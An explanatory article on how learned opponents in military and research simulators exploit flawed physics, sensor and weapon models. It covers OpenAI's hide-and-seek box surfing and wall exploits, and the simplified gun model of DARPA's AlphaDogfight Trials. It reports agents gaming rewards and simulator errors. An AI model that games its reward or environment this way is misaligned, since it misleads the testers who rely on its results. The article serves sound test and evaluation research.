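# How reinforcement-learning opponents exploit errors in simulated physics, sensors and weapons

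## Why a learned opponent finds the simulator's errors

An autonomous military system, such as an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own manoeuvres, has to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. Engineers can rehearse that encounter in a simulator, a computer model of vehicles, sensors, weapons and terrain. They can script the simulated enemy or train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, the rule that the program, usually called the agent, uses to turn its observations into actions.

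A learned opponent is an adversary that learned its policy through reinforcement learning in simulation, and the system under test is the autonomous system it is meant to challenge. Good opponents to train against are scarce at the start, so engineers often use self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself and the opposition gets harder as the agent improves. The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest of the US defence research agency DARPA, trained their most advanced adversary agents this way.

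Learned opponents appeal to testers because a script contains only the tactics its writers thought of. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the central difficulty with autonomous systems is that no human operator stays in continuous control, so the system must observe and decide for itself across a wide range of conditions. Its performance in untested scenarios is unknown because it has components whose inner workings nobody can read. The guidebook's remedies include heavy use of simulation and adversarial testing, and a learned opponent combines the two.

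Live exercises could not supply the practice a learned opponent needs. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II ran 12,800 battles a day, and the agents still needed about five days at that rate. The same group collected 212,000 battles in 44 hours in OpSim, a military planning simulator. By comparison, AI agents can fly live air-to-air engagements in one modified F-16, the VISTA. According to *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), the VISTA takes too much money and time to serve a planned fleet of more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft, and it does not face uncooperative adversaries.

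King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that learned policies flew a real XQ-58A Valkyrie drone against simulated opponents in a US Air Force flight. RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* describes agents that learn to plan missions against air defences inside the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling, a standard US defence combat simulator.

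All of these simulators simplify reality. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it matches reality in the respects that matter for a stated use, so the same program can have high fidelity for planning fuel and low fidelity for a gunfight. A fidelity artifact is an effect that occurs in the simulator but not in reality. An exploit is a behaviour that succeeds only because of such an artifact.

### Good tactics and overrated tactics

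Let J_sim(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns in the simulator, and J_real(π) what the same policy would earn in reality under the same reward. For an opponent, both can simply be win rates against the system under test. The simulator's error for that policy is the difference, so

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + error(π).

Training searches for the policy with the highest J_sim. A policy can score highly because it performs well or because the simulator overestimates its performance. The agent can't tell these apart from the training signal, which gives only the sum of true performance and simulator error.

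Suppose the opponent has 1,000 tactics, each of which would truly win 50% of its fights. The simulator's estimate of each win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The errors average out to zero, and about two thirds of the estimates fall between 45% and 55%, so most people would call the simulator decent. But training picks the tactic with the highest estimate. According to Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, that estimate exceeds the tactic's true win rate by the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives formulas that put this maximum at about 3.24 for N = 1,000. The overestimate is therefore 5 × 3.24, or about 16 percentage points, so the chosen tactic appears to win about 66% of its fights when it truly wins 50%.

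More simulated fights will not correct the figure. The underlying inequality, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse, is that the expected maximum of several random scores is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example from inside the learning algorithm. An agent chooses between an exit with zero reward and a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 each but vary widely, and a few lucky draws can make the worse choice look better. More draws average out that sampling noise, but the error in the combat example comes from the simulator and is the same in every run.

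Tactics also differ in real quality, which weakens this result. If true win rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, Arbuzov's formula for unequal candidates implies that the best-looking of 1,000 tactics appears to win about 73% of the time and truly wins about 61%, so half of its apparent advantage is real. A surprising victory selected by training is therefore not necessarily false, but the tactic's apparent advantage should be discounted, and discounted more when the simulator's error is larger relative to the real differences between tactics.

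### Why a directed search does worse

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors. In the first example, raising the number of tactics from a thousand to a million increases the apparent win rate only from 66% to about 74%. Reinforcement learning instead tries variations on its current policy, keeps those that bring more reward, and makes further variations from there.

Suppose a tactic consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to turn early or to hold fire, none of which affects the true win rate of 50%. For each choice, the simulator wrongly adds half a point to the win rate for one option and subtracts half a point for the other. The error for a randomly chosen tactic then has a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as before. But a search that changes one choice at a time, and keeps each change that raises the simulated win rate, needs only about 100 comparisons to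 find the overrated option for every choice. The resulting tactic wins 100% of the time in the simulator, though its true win rate is still 50%. Random sampling would find that tactic about once in 10^30 tries.

The search is harder in practice than in the example, because real errors do not add up so neatly and the win rates measured in training are noisy. The same reasoning still holds as long as a small step towards an error brings a small increase in reward. An agent that finds a slight unphysical gain in speed by chance will repeat the action that produced it, with variations, and some of those will produce a larger gain.

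Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove that finding the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward measures the simulator's error at each step. The algorithms that learn to win fights are therefore equally suited to finding simulator errors. An opponent in training is rewarded only for winning, so it drifts towards the errors that help it win.

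### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics has a name and a formula for the effect. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimization bias. They start from a simulator whose parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients or time delays, are uncertain. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside a policy, J(θ) for its expected reward averaged over all plausible parameter values, and Ĵ_n(θ) for its average over n sampled settings. The bias is

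E[max Ĵ_n(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where both maxima run over θ. The first term is what the best policy on the sample appears to achieve, averaged over possible samples; the second is what the truly best policy achieves. The difference can never be negative, and the reason is short. On any sample, the highest score is at least the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's score is correct on average.

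In one illustration, a passenger in a catapult may be on Mars or Venus and wants the lowest possible flight. The passenger controls only how far the spring is extended, and chooses that setting using data from n earlier launches. If most of those launches happened by chance to be on Mars, the chosen setting will suit Mars too well, and will look better on those launches than it will perform on average.

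Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected overestimate does not grow, and generally shrinks, as more settings are sampled. This supports domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that a policy cannot depend on one setting. The proof assumes that the sampled settings are right on average. If the collision code lets objects slip through walls at every mass and friction value, each sample contains the same error and averaging does not remove it.

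Dann and colleagues argue that even a well-validated simulator can have errors that matter, because validation usually measures average accuracy, while an agent's score depends on the errors along the path it chooses. A model can be 99% accurate and still fail at one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) adds that, for systems with an element of chance, a simulator's predictive accuracy does not necessarily indicate how well policies trained in it will perform in the real world.

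In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setup where no assignment rule could raise employment above the level of random placement. A standard method, which judges rules using a statistical model that helped choose them, estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and the evaluators use separate data for choosing and for judging. A model's bias can be small on the data used to build it but large in the conditions a new policy leads to. A similar problem can arise in combat simulation, because validation flights mostly record how people fly, and a learned opponent need not stay near those conditions.

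### Where the errors sit

Physics and collision errors come from how a simulator moves objects and detects contact. Physics engines advance in steps of a few milliseconds and push overlapping bodies apart. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a fault in PhysX, a widely used engine. PhysX reported an overlap of about two centimetres between a can and the wall of a basket when the two were not touching. It removed the false overlap in a single step, and in one episode the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. A fault like this adds energy that an agent rewarded for moving objects can exploit. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited simulated motion in a different way, by learning to surf on boxes.

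Sensor errors give the opponent information it could not have in reality. The most common is perfect state information, meaning exact knowledge of both sides' positions, speeds and attitudes, which the simulator already computes. The opponent can then time a turn to the instant its target begins to roll, whereas a real radar would provide a late and noisy estimate. Sensor errors also include errors in models of radio signals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the learning agent as "an optimizer over the simulator", lists radio models that reward physically impossible placements among the common bugs in drone simulations.

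The real behaviour of weapons is complicated and often secret, so many simulators replace it with a weapon engagement zone, a region around an aircraft in which the simulator counts its weapon as effective. If the gun cannot miss inside the zone, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a high-aspect shot, taken from in front of the target with the two aircraft closing fast, is far more dependable in the simulator than in the air.

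Omitted rules and constraints are harder to notice because nothing in the simulator shows that they are missing. A simulator may leave out fuel, the danger of flying through debris, or a safety rule that real pilots obey in training. People observe such limits even when the simulator doesn't enforce them, but Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent has only the limits that someone has programmed.

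Finally, errors can occur in the software around the simulator, which starts and ends episodes, passes commands and keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists data queues that carry over from one episode to the next, position updates that run twice in one step, and delays that the program measures before an action even though it computes the reward afterwards. An agent can exploit these errors even though they are not mistakes in how the simulator models the world.

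Sorting the errors matters because they show up differently in logs. A can moving at 22 metres per second appears as an impossible number. When an opponent ignores debris, however, every logged value is plausible, and only someone who knows what a pilot would fear can see the error.

### Simulator flaws and reward flaws

Agents also do unwanted things in simulators that have no errors. Dharna and colleagues cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score rewards hitting targets along the course. An agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The game had not malfunctioned, and a replica with real boats and the same scoring would have rewarded the same circling.

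A third quantity makes the difference plain. Let U(π) be the value of a policy by the standard the testers actually care about, measured on the same scale as the reward. Then

J_sim − U = (J_sim − J_real) + (J_real − U).

The first bracket is the error from the simulator, and the second is the error from the reward. Better physics can shrink the first but not the second. A learned opponent that sacrifices half its force to win quickly may be exploiting a flaw in the reward. The tactic might work in the field, but no commander would order it.

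Some exploits could be blamed on either the simulator or the reward. In an early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek world, the ground had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The fault could be in the simulator, because real playgrounds have edges, or in the reward, because it didn't penalize leaving. The researchers fixed both by adding boundary walls and a penalty for going outside them. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flaw of the environment but acknowledge that the boundary between the categories is fuzzy. The same question arises when a simulated aircraft wins by flying out of the area. If the real aircraft could leave too, the simulator is right and the problem is in the scoring rule.

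### Two ways a test can mislead

A simulator error can make a sound system fail against something that no real enemy could do. Zhou and colleagues show how easily a simulator produces such failures even without an adversary. They audited a robot-control model called LingBot-VA on five tasks that involve putting objects into containers or stacking bowls, and 40 of its 44 failures contained a false ejection of the kind that threw the can. To test how the ejections affected the outcome, they replayed recorded episodes with the same actions but limited the speed at which the engine pushes bodies apart. On the can-and-basket task, this change turned 18 of the model's 23 failures into successes. Those ejections were accidental, but a learned opponent that had found the same fault could trigger it on purpose in every fight. Developers might then spend months defending their system against an attack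 that works only in simulation.

The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, is to pass a weak system because the opponent learned an exploit instead of a realistic attack. Once an exploit wins nearly every training fight, the agent gains almost nothing by learning to flank, hide or coordinate. If the system under test is immune to the exploit, or if engineers patch the simulator shortly before the test, the opponent has few other tactics and the system looks strong. Training also discards real tactics that are less effective in the simulator than in reality. A system trained in the same simulator may also owe its wins to an artifact. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successes on the container and stacking tasks contained an ejection, most of them on the task where a can that flies out of the basket may land back in it.

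One test can produce both mistakes. We can add one more tactic to the 1,000 that truly win 50%. This one truly wins 62%, but the simulator puts it at 60%. Training will usually pass it over for the overrated tactic, which truly wins 50% but scores 66% in the simulator. A system that should lose half its fights against the overrated tactic then appears to lose two thirds of them, and the testers may reject it unfairly. If they recognise the exploit and discard the result, they still have not tested the system against the tactic that would beat it 62% of the time. Accreditation is an official finding that a simulator is acceptable for a particular use, governed for US operational tests by the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024). It does not rule out these mistakes if the evidence behind it came only from scripted opponents, which do not search for the simulator's errors.

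## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) contains some of the clearest examples of learned opponents exploiting simulated physics. Bowen Baker and six colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek against each other, to test whether competition alone would lead the agents to use tools. It did, and the agents also found several ways to win that depended on errors or omissions in the simulated world, one of which became part of the paper's main result.

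### The rules of the game

The simulation ran on MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls, according to *SRL* (2023), a paper on a large-scale training system also tested on this game. An agent could push itself across the floor, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

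Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the simulator held the seekers still and gave no rewards. At each later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or climbing a ramp, so they would learn to use these objects only if that helped them hide or seek.

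The agents trained by self-play using Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change a policy. During play, each agent's policy received information about other agents and objects only if they were in front of the agent and in its line of sight. During training, OpenAI also gave a second network information about the hidden ones, but that network only estimated future reward and chose no actions. The exploits came from how the simulator handled movement and contact, not from perfect state information.

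### Six stages of strategy

The researchers divided the training into six stages. The table shows how many games, or episodes, the agents had played when each stage began. The figures up to and including box surfing come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million episodes.

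| Stage | Games so far | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| Shelter building | about 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
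| Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The strategies in the first four stages don't rely on errors in the simulator, and children could use them with real boxes and a real ramp. Each new skill also changed what the other team had reason to learn, since seekers have little use for a ramp until they have a shelter to climb into.

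The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage because the seekers seemed to have no tool left. They appeared to be right for roughly the next 270 million games, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages had taken. If they had stopped at 300 million, they would have published four stages of sensible play and never learned that their agents could surf. Similarly, a tester who has trained an opponent for a long time and seen nothing odd may have stopped before an exploit appeared.

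### How box surfing works

The hiders could lock a ramp in place, but a seeker could still climb it. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so a surfing seeker took an unlocked box to the locked ramp, climbed the ramp and moved onto the box. It then grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself towards the shelter, which moved the box too. From the top of the box, the seeker could see over the shelter's walls.

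The final push is the step that real physics rules out. The designers moved their agents by applying a horizontal force directly to the agent's body, and the simulator applied this force whether or not the agent was on the ground. Write F for the force, m_a and m_b for the masses of the agent and the box, and R for the friction between the loaded box and the floor. An agent that grabs the box under it moves with the box as one body. Whenever F exceeds R, the pair accelerates at

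a = (F − R) / (m_a + m_b).

A person standing on a real box cannot supply the F in this equation, because to push themselves forward they have to push backward on the box, and if they are also holding on to it, the two pushes cancel. They can make the box lurch by shifting their weight suddenly, but they can't glide across a room on it. The simulated force acted from outside the agent and the box, as the thrust from a fan would. The rule would be roughly right for a machine that carries a fan, so whether surfing counts as a tactic depends partly on what the agent represents.

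The shortcut does little harm while agents stay on the floor, because friction with the floor gives a real walker or wheeled robot a similar push. Testing ordinary movement would probably not have revealed the error. It matters only when an agent stands on an object it is also holding, which rarely happens in random play.

This may be why surfing took so long to appear. A seeker also gains almost nothing by taking a box to a distant ramp or climbing onto the box there. The reward rises only when the seeker then grabs the box and rides it somewhere useful, so the whole sequence has to happen by chance a few times before training can strengthen it.

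### What surfing did to the hiders

The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, which left the seekers with nothing to ride. They took 70 to 80 million games to learn this defense, compared with about 10 million for the defense against ramps. Baker told Quanta Magazine that when one side learns a skill, the other comes under pressure to adapt. The pressure is the same whether or not the skill would work in reality, because the hiders' reward depends only on whether a seeker sees them.

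With accurate physics, the hiders would have had much less reason to lock a spare box. Once the ramps were fixed at the edge of the play area, a seeker could still have climbed onto a box there, but could not have moved it while standing on it. The seekers' best attack relied on the physics error, and the hiders spent part of their preparation time guarding against it.

Even occasional surfing can be enough to make hiders lock the spare boxes. Each step in which a seeker sees a hider lowers the hiders' score by 2 points, because their reward drops from +1 to −1. Suppose, for illustration, that a surfing seeker reaches the shelter halfway through the 144 scored steps and keeps a hider in view for the remaining 72, so the hiders lose 144 points. Suppose also that locking the spare boxes delays the shelter and exposes the hiders for five extra steps, which loses them 10 points. Locking then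 raises the hiders' average score if the seekers would otherwise surf in more than 10/144 of games, or about 7%. If surfing is impossible, locking only loses points, and training should gradually remove it.

Once the hiders lock every box, surfing should become rare, but it would work again as soon as they stopped. Someone who watched only the finished agents might never see surfing, and the hiders would seem to lock boxes for no reason. An autonomous system that trains against a learned opponent can pick up habits in the same way. It might keep a sensor pointed in a direction from which only a simulated aircraft could attack, which would waste the sensor's time in the field.

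### Running away forever

Some exploits stop the other side from learning anything. In the early builds, the ground had no edge, so a hider could pick up a wall and run off behind it. The preparation phase gave it a head start of 96 steps, after which it had to keep the wall between itself and the seekers for only 144 more. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders always won. A seeker in that position receives −1 at every step whatever it does, so training has no basis for preferring one action to another. Surfing had a different effect because the hiders could already defeat it by locking.

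The original accounts differ on some details. In OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, as Packt Hub relays it, the hiders run with a box, and this happens "in rare cases". Both accounts can be right if agents found the trick in few training runs but it always worked once found. The wall and the box may also be the same object, since some of the movable boxes were long and served as barriers.

The designers surrounded the play area with walls and also added a 10-point penalty for leaving it. By comparison, a hider can earn one point per step by staying hidden. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the penalty was a backup in case agents found a way through the walls. The precaution was sensible, because the hiders did find a way to get ramps through the walls.

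### Ramps through walls and seekers in the air

A hider could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, even though Quanta Magazine says the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. OpenAI attributed the exploit to MuJoCo's contact physics. It probably worked because of how the engine corrects overlaps between objects. If an agent pushes an object hard enough to drive it most of the way through a thin wall, the shortest way out of the overlap can be on the far side.

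Removing a ramp is better for the hiders than locking it, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box. If the hiders had learned to remove both ramps in every game, the seekers could never have surfed, and one exploit would have hidden the other. Fixing the contact error might then have revealed surfing, and the designers could easily have mistaken it for a problem caused by the fix.

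OpenAI listed ramp removal among the surprising behaviours and did not count it as a stage. In a simpler, single-room version of the game, the researchers also penalised agents for taking objects out of the play area. *AutoDIME* (2022), a later study that used a slightly modified form of this version, set a 10-point penalty for leaving the area or taking an object out of it. Such a penalty discourages agents from pushing a ramp through the wall but does not fix the weakness in the wall, so an agent that could gain more than 10 points by removing a ramp would still have a reason to do it.

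The seekers also exploited ramps. In a tweet that Tech Monitor reproduces, OpenAI reported that seekers who run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle "can launch themselves upward". From the air they could look down on the hiders. OpenAI presented this as another surprise but did not explain the mechanism. The engine may have added energy while correcting an overlap, as PhysX did when it threw the can out of the basket. But a runner who hits a real ramp at speed also leaves the ground, so part of the jump may be physically realistic. Telling the two effects apart would require knowing the seeker's speed before and after it touched the ramp.

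Another trick exploited a rule of the game and required no error in the physics. In a variant of the game described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, hiders trapped the seekers during the preparation phase, when the simulator holds them still for 96 steps. A military simulator that freezes one force while the other deploys would give agents the same opportunity.

### Why surfing stayed in

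The team could probably have ended surfing with one more rule, such as cancelling the movement force whenever an agent stands on the object it is holding. Instead, it left the force unchanged and reported surfing and the defence against it as the fifth and sixth stages. That made sense for a study of how many rounds of strategy and counter-strategy competition can produce, since the defence added another round. Near the end of the paper, however, the researchers mention surfing among the small inaccuracies their agents were good at exploiting, and call for ways to build environments without such behaviour. In a test of a military system, the same two stages would have been a reason to stop and repair the simulator.

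OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". In a 2019 article for the news site Inverse, Benson quotes Baker as saying that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge". The designers had chosen the movement rule themselves, so they almost certainly knew about it, but they had apparently not considered what it would allow an agent on top of a box to do. Someone reviewing a simulator's list of assumptions may likewise know every rule and still miss what a particular combination of them permits.

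Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* reports that Baker thought unexpected behaviours could become a safety problem in more complex environments, but found it hopeful that agents might solve problems in ways people had not thought of.

### How scale affected the stages

Baker told Benson that the agents needed nearly 500 million games to get as far as surfing, and that these took five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel. The average was more than 1,100 games a second.

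The researchers also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the policy. With their standard batch of 64,000 short sequences, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. With 32,000, they needed about as many games but more time. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it in the number of games allowed. The experiment did not measure when surfing appeared, but seekers have little reason to surf while they can still carry a ramp to the shelter. A team with a smaller training budget could therefore have used the same simulator and never seen the exploit. *SRL* describes four stages of training in this environment, the last of which is the locking of ramps.

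When the researchers randomized less of the environment, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just ran away with boxes as movable shields. More variety made such simple tactics less reliable and pushed the agents towards strategies that worked in many layouts. Surfing was one of them, because an agent could always push itself while standing on a box, even though the number of boxes and the positions of the walls changed from game to game. Domain randomization therefore did not discourage surfing, and it probably helped the agents reach it by supporting the later stages.

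Newer agents may need far less practice. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, in which hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million games to learn to build shelters and 100 million to learn to use ramps. The comparison is loose because a round is not the same unit as a training episode. The behaviours the study highlights are also ordinary tool use, not surfing. But if agents can learn to use ramps within ten rounds, testers should not assume that an exploit like surfing will take a long time to find.

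## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the flights that followed

OpenAI's seekers exploited a crude rule for how bodies move. The simulator in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 had a good model of motion but a very simple one of the gun. The leading agents won mainly through how they used that gun, and enough of the simulator's formulas are public to explain why.

### The contest

DARPA organised the trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that tries to build pilots' trust in AI through dogfighting, close-range combat between aircraft in sight of each other. The eight teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The finalists were Lockheed Martin and Heron Systems, and the other six teams were Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, EpiSci, SoarTech,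 Perspecta Labs and the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

DeMay, White and colleagues built the trials' simulator with others at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their paper, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), describes the simulator and the practice opponents that came with it. The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A more capable one followed a script that chose its response based on the state of the fight, and the best had learned by self-play. At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled just to fly. Two months later, the leading agents were performing manoeuvres similar to the basic ones that fighter pilots learn.

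The final took place online in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent, Falco, then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five fights. DeMay and colleagues attributed Heron's success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". Against the other teams' software, Falco scored 213 kills and was destroyed 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

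*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), by the team that finished second, gives the most detailed public account of the simulator. The aircraft were F-16s in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator that engineers generally consider very accurate. An agent could read the state of the fight and set its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle up to 50 times per simulated second. It had perfect state information, including both aircraft's remaining health. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below 1,000 feet, a limit that pilots call the hard deck. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

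### How the simulated gun worked

The agents had no trigger to pull. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside its weapon engagement zone, which Pope and colleagues define as a cone of 2 degrees aperture extending from the nose, effective only between 500 and 3,000 feet. For an opponent d feet away in this zone,

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500.

The rate climbs from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, and any closer than that the gun does nothing.

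Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Graham Warwick's report on the final, gives the cone as 1 degree. The two figures probably describe the same cone, measured once from edge to edge and once from the centre line, because Lockheed's reward for a shot applies when the target is within 1 degree of the nose. If so, the cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet, 35 feet at 1,000 and 17 feet at 500.

Benjamin Bell, who led Falco's development, told Aviation Week that using the cone avoided having to teach the agent when to fire, because the data for learning that are "really sparse". An agent that must both aim and time its shots rarely hits anything by chance, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. The cone was meant to make learning easier, not to predict how a real cannon would perform.

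Other dogfight simulators use similar shortcuts. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* describes one in which an aircraft inside the zone takes damage at a constant rate and is destroyed in one second. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses JSBSim, but gives an aircraft in the zone an 80% chance of destruction at every simulation step. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, as the paper's physics steps do, fewer than one target in a hundred survives three hundredths of a second in the zone, so an agent only needs to sweep its nose across the enemy to destroy it.

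### What a head-on pass was worth

Take two aircraft that fly straight at each other with a closing speed of v feet per second, and let one of them keep its nose on the other throughout. The target crosses the 2,500 feet of the zone in 2500/v seconds. Since the damage rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 on the way in, it averages one half, so the total damage is

½ × 2500/v = 1250/v.

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, roughly 1,000 miles per hour, the pass lasts 1.7 seconds and deals 0.83 damage. An attacker who closes at v feet per second and breaks off at a distance of b feet deals (3000 − b)² / 5000v. The table shows how much of the damage comes late in the pass.

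| Attacker breaks off at | Share of the full damage | Damage at 1,500 ft/s | Damage at 1,200 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 16% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 ft | 64% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 800 ft | 77% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 500 ft | 100% | 0.83 | 1.04 |

Whether a single pass destroys an aircraft depends on the aircraft's starting health, which Pope and colleagues don't give. It is probably 1, because the damage rate peaks at exactly 1 per second, a natural scale if one second of fire at the closest range is meant to destroy a healthy aircraft. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) uses a starting health of 1 in its own simulator. With a health of 1, a perfect pass is lethal at any closing speed up to 1,250 feet per second, or about 425 miles per hour for each aircraft, which is an ordinary dogfight speed.

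Pope and colleagues report in the Lockheed paper that some training fights ended one step after the first shot. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second, and the formula can remove at most 0.02 health in that time, so gunfire could not have destroyed a healthy aircraft that quickly. Some of those aircraft may have hit the hard deck instead. Another possibility is that starting health was lower than 1, in which case the head-on attack was even deadlier than the table suggests.

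### Why the model favoured shots from the front

Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot and the opponent cannot. The simulated gun also works well from there. An attacker 1,500 feet behind a target and flying at the same speed deals 0.6 damage per second and destroys the target in 1.7 seconds. But the attacker has to get into that position first, which can take a long time or never happen against a good opponent.

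In the championship rounds, the two aircraft started from neutral positions, with neither at an advantage, and soon met roughly nose to nose. Pilots call this meeting the merge and usually treat it as the start of a turning contest. In the simulator, it was also a chance to deal most or all of the damage needed to win. The damage formula depended only on distance, so a shot from the front did as much damage as a shot from behind at the same range.

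When two aircraft attack each other head-on, the range is the same for both, so they take damage at the same rate and the result depends on which one aims more steadily. An agent with slightly better aim than its opponents should therefore seek the exchange every time. If the opponent chooses not to point back, as a human pilot might out of habit, the attacker takes no damage.

Such aim was possible because the simulator gave agents perfect state information, including their target's exact position. At 1,000 feet the edge of the cone is about 17 feet from its centre line, so an agent that misjudges its target's position by 20 feet to one side misses completely.

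### What the gun model left out

Pope and colleagues list fuel but not ammunition among the simulator's quantities. A real F-16 carries about 510 cannon shells and fires about 100 a second, so it runs out after roughly five seconds of firing, or three full passes at 1,500 feet per second. The omission probably decided few of Heron's fights, because most ended quickly. It would matter more in a long fight, where an agent could keep its nose near the enemy and inflict small amounts of damage without running out of shells.

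Shells also take time to arrive. If they average 3,000 feet per second, they take two thirds of a second to travel 2,000 feet. A target crossing the line of fire at 700 feet per second moves about 470 feet in that time, so a real pilot has to aim far ahead of it. The simulated gun instantly hits whatever the nose points at, so agents learned to aim crossing shots in a way that would miss with a real gun. The error is much smaller in a true head-on pass, because the target is barely moving sideways.

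The simulator represented dispersion, the spread of shells around the aiming point, only roughly, through the fall in damage with distance. Fewer shells from a real burst hit a distant target, but the number also varies by luck, while the simulated gun always dealt the same damage at a given distance. The simulator also ignored the target's shape. It scored shots by the angle to the aircraft's centre, although an aircraft seen from the front is a much smaller target than one seen from above in a hard turn. Guaranteed hits and ignoring target size probably did more than the other omissions to overrate the head-on attack.

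Collisions seem to have had no effect. Pope and colleagues list three endings: zero health, the hard deck and the time limit. One of Lockheed's policies had a penalty for getting too close, but it was meant to stop the agent from overshooting an aircraft it was chasing.

The missing collision rule matters because the closest part of the pass is both the most valuable and the most dangerous. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, an aircraft that keeps shooting until 500 feet has a third of a second before a collision. A 9 g turn, about the hardest an F-16 can make, moves it only about 16 feet sideways in that time. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent, Falco, veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. If a crash had counted as a loss for both sides, training would have given Falco a reason to break off sooner. According to the table,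 an attacker who breaks off at 1,000 feet gives up more than a third of the damage.

### How Lockheed's agent learned to attack head-on

Lockheed's agent combined three separately trained policies with a fourth, the policy selector, that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three, called control zone, learned the traditional approach of getting behind the opponent. Its reward depended on the angles of both aircraft and was highest when the agent was directly behind its opponent and pointed at it.

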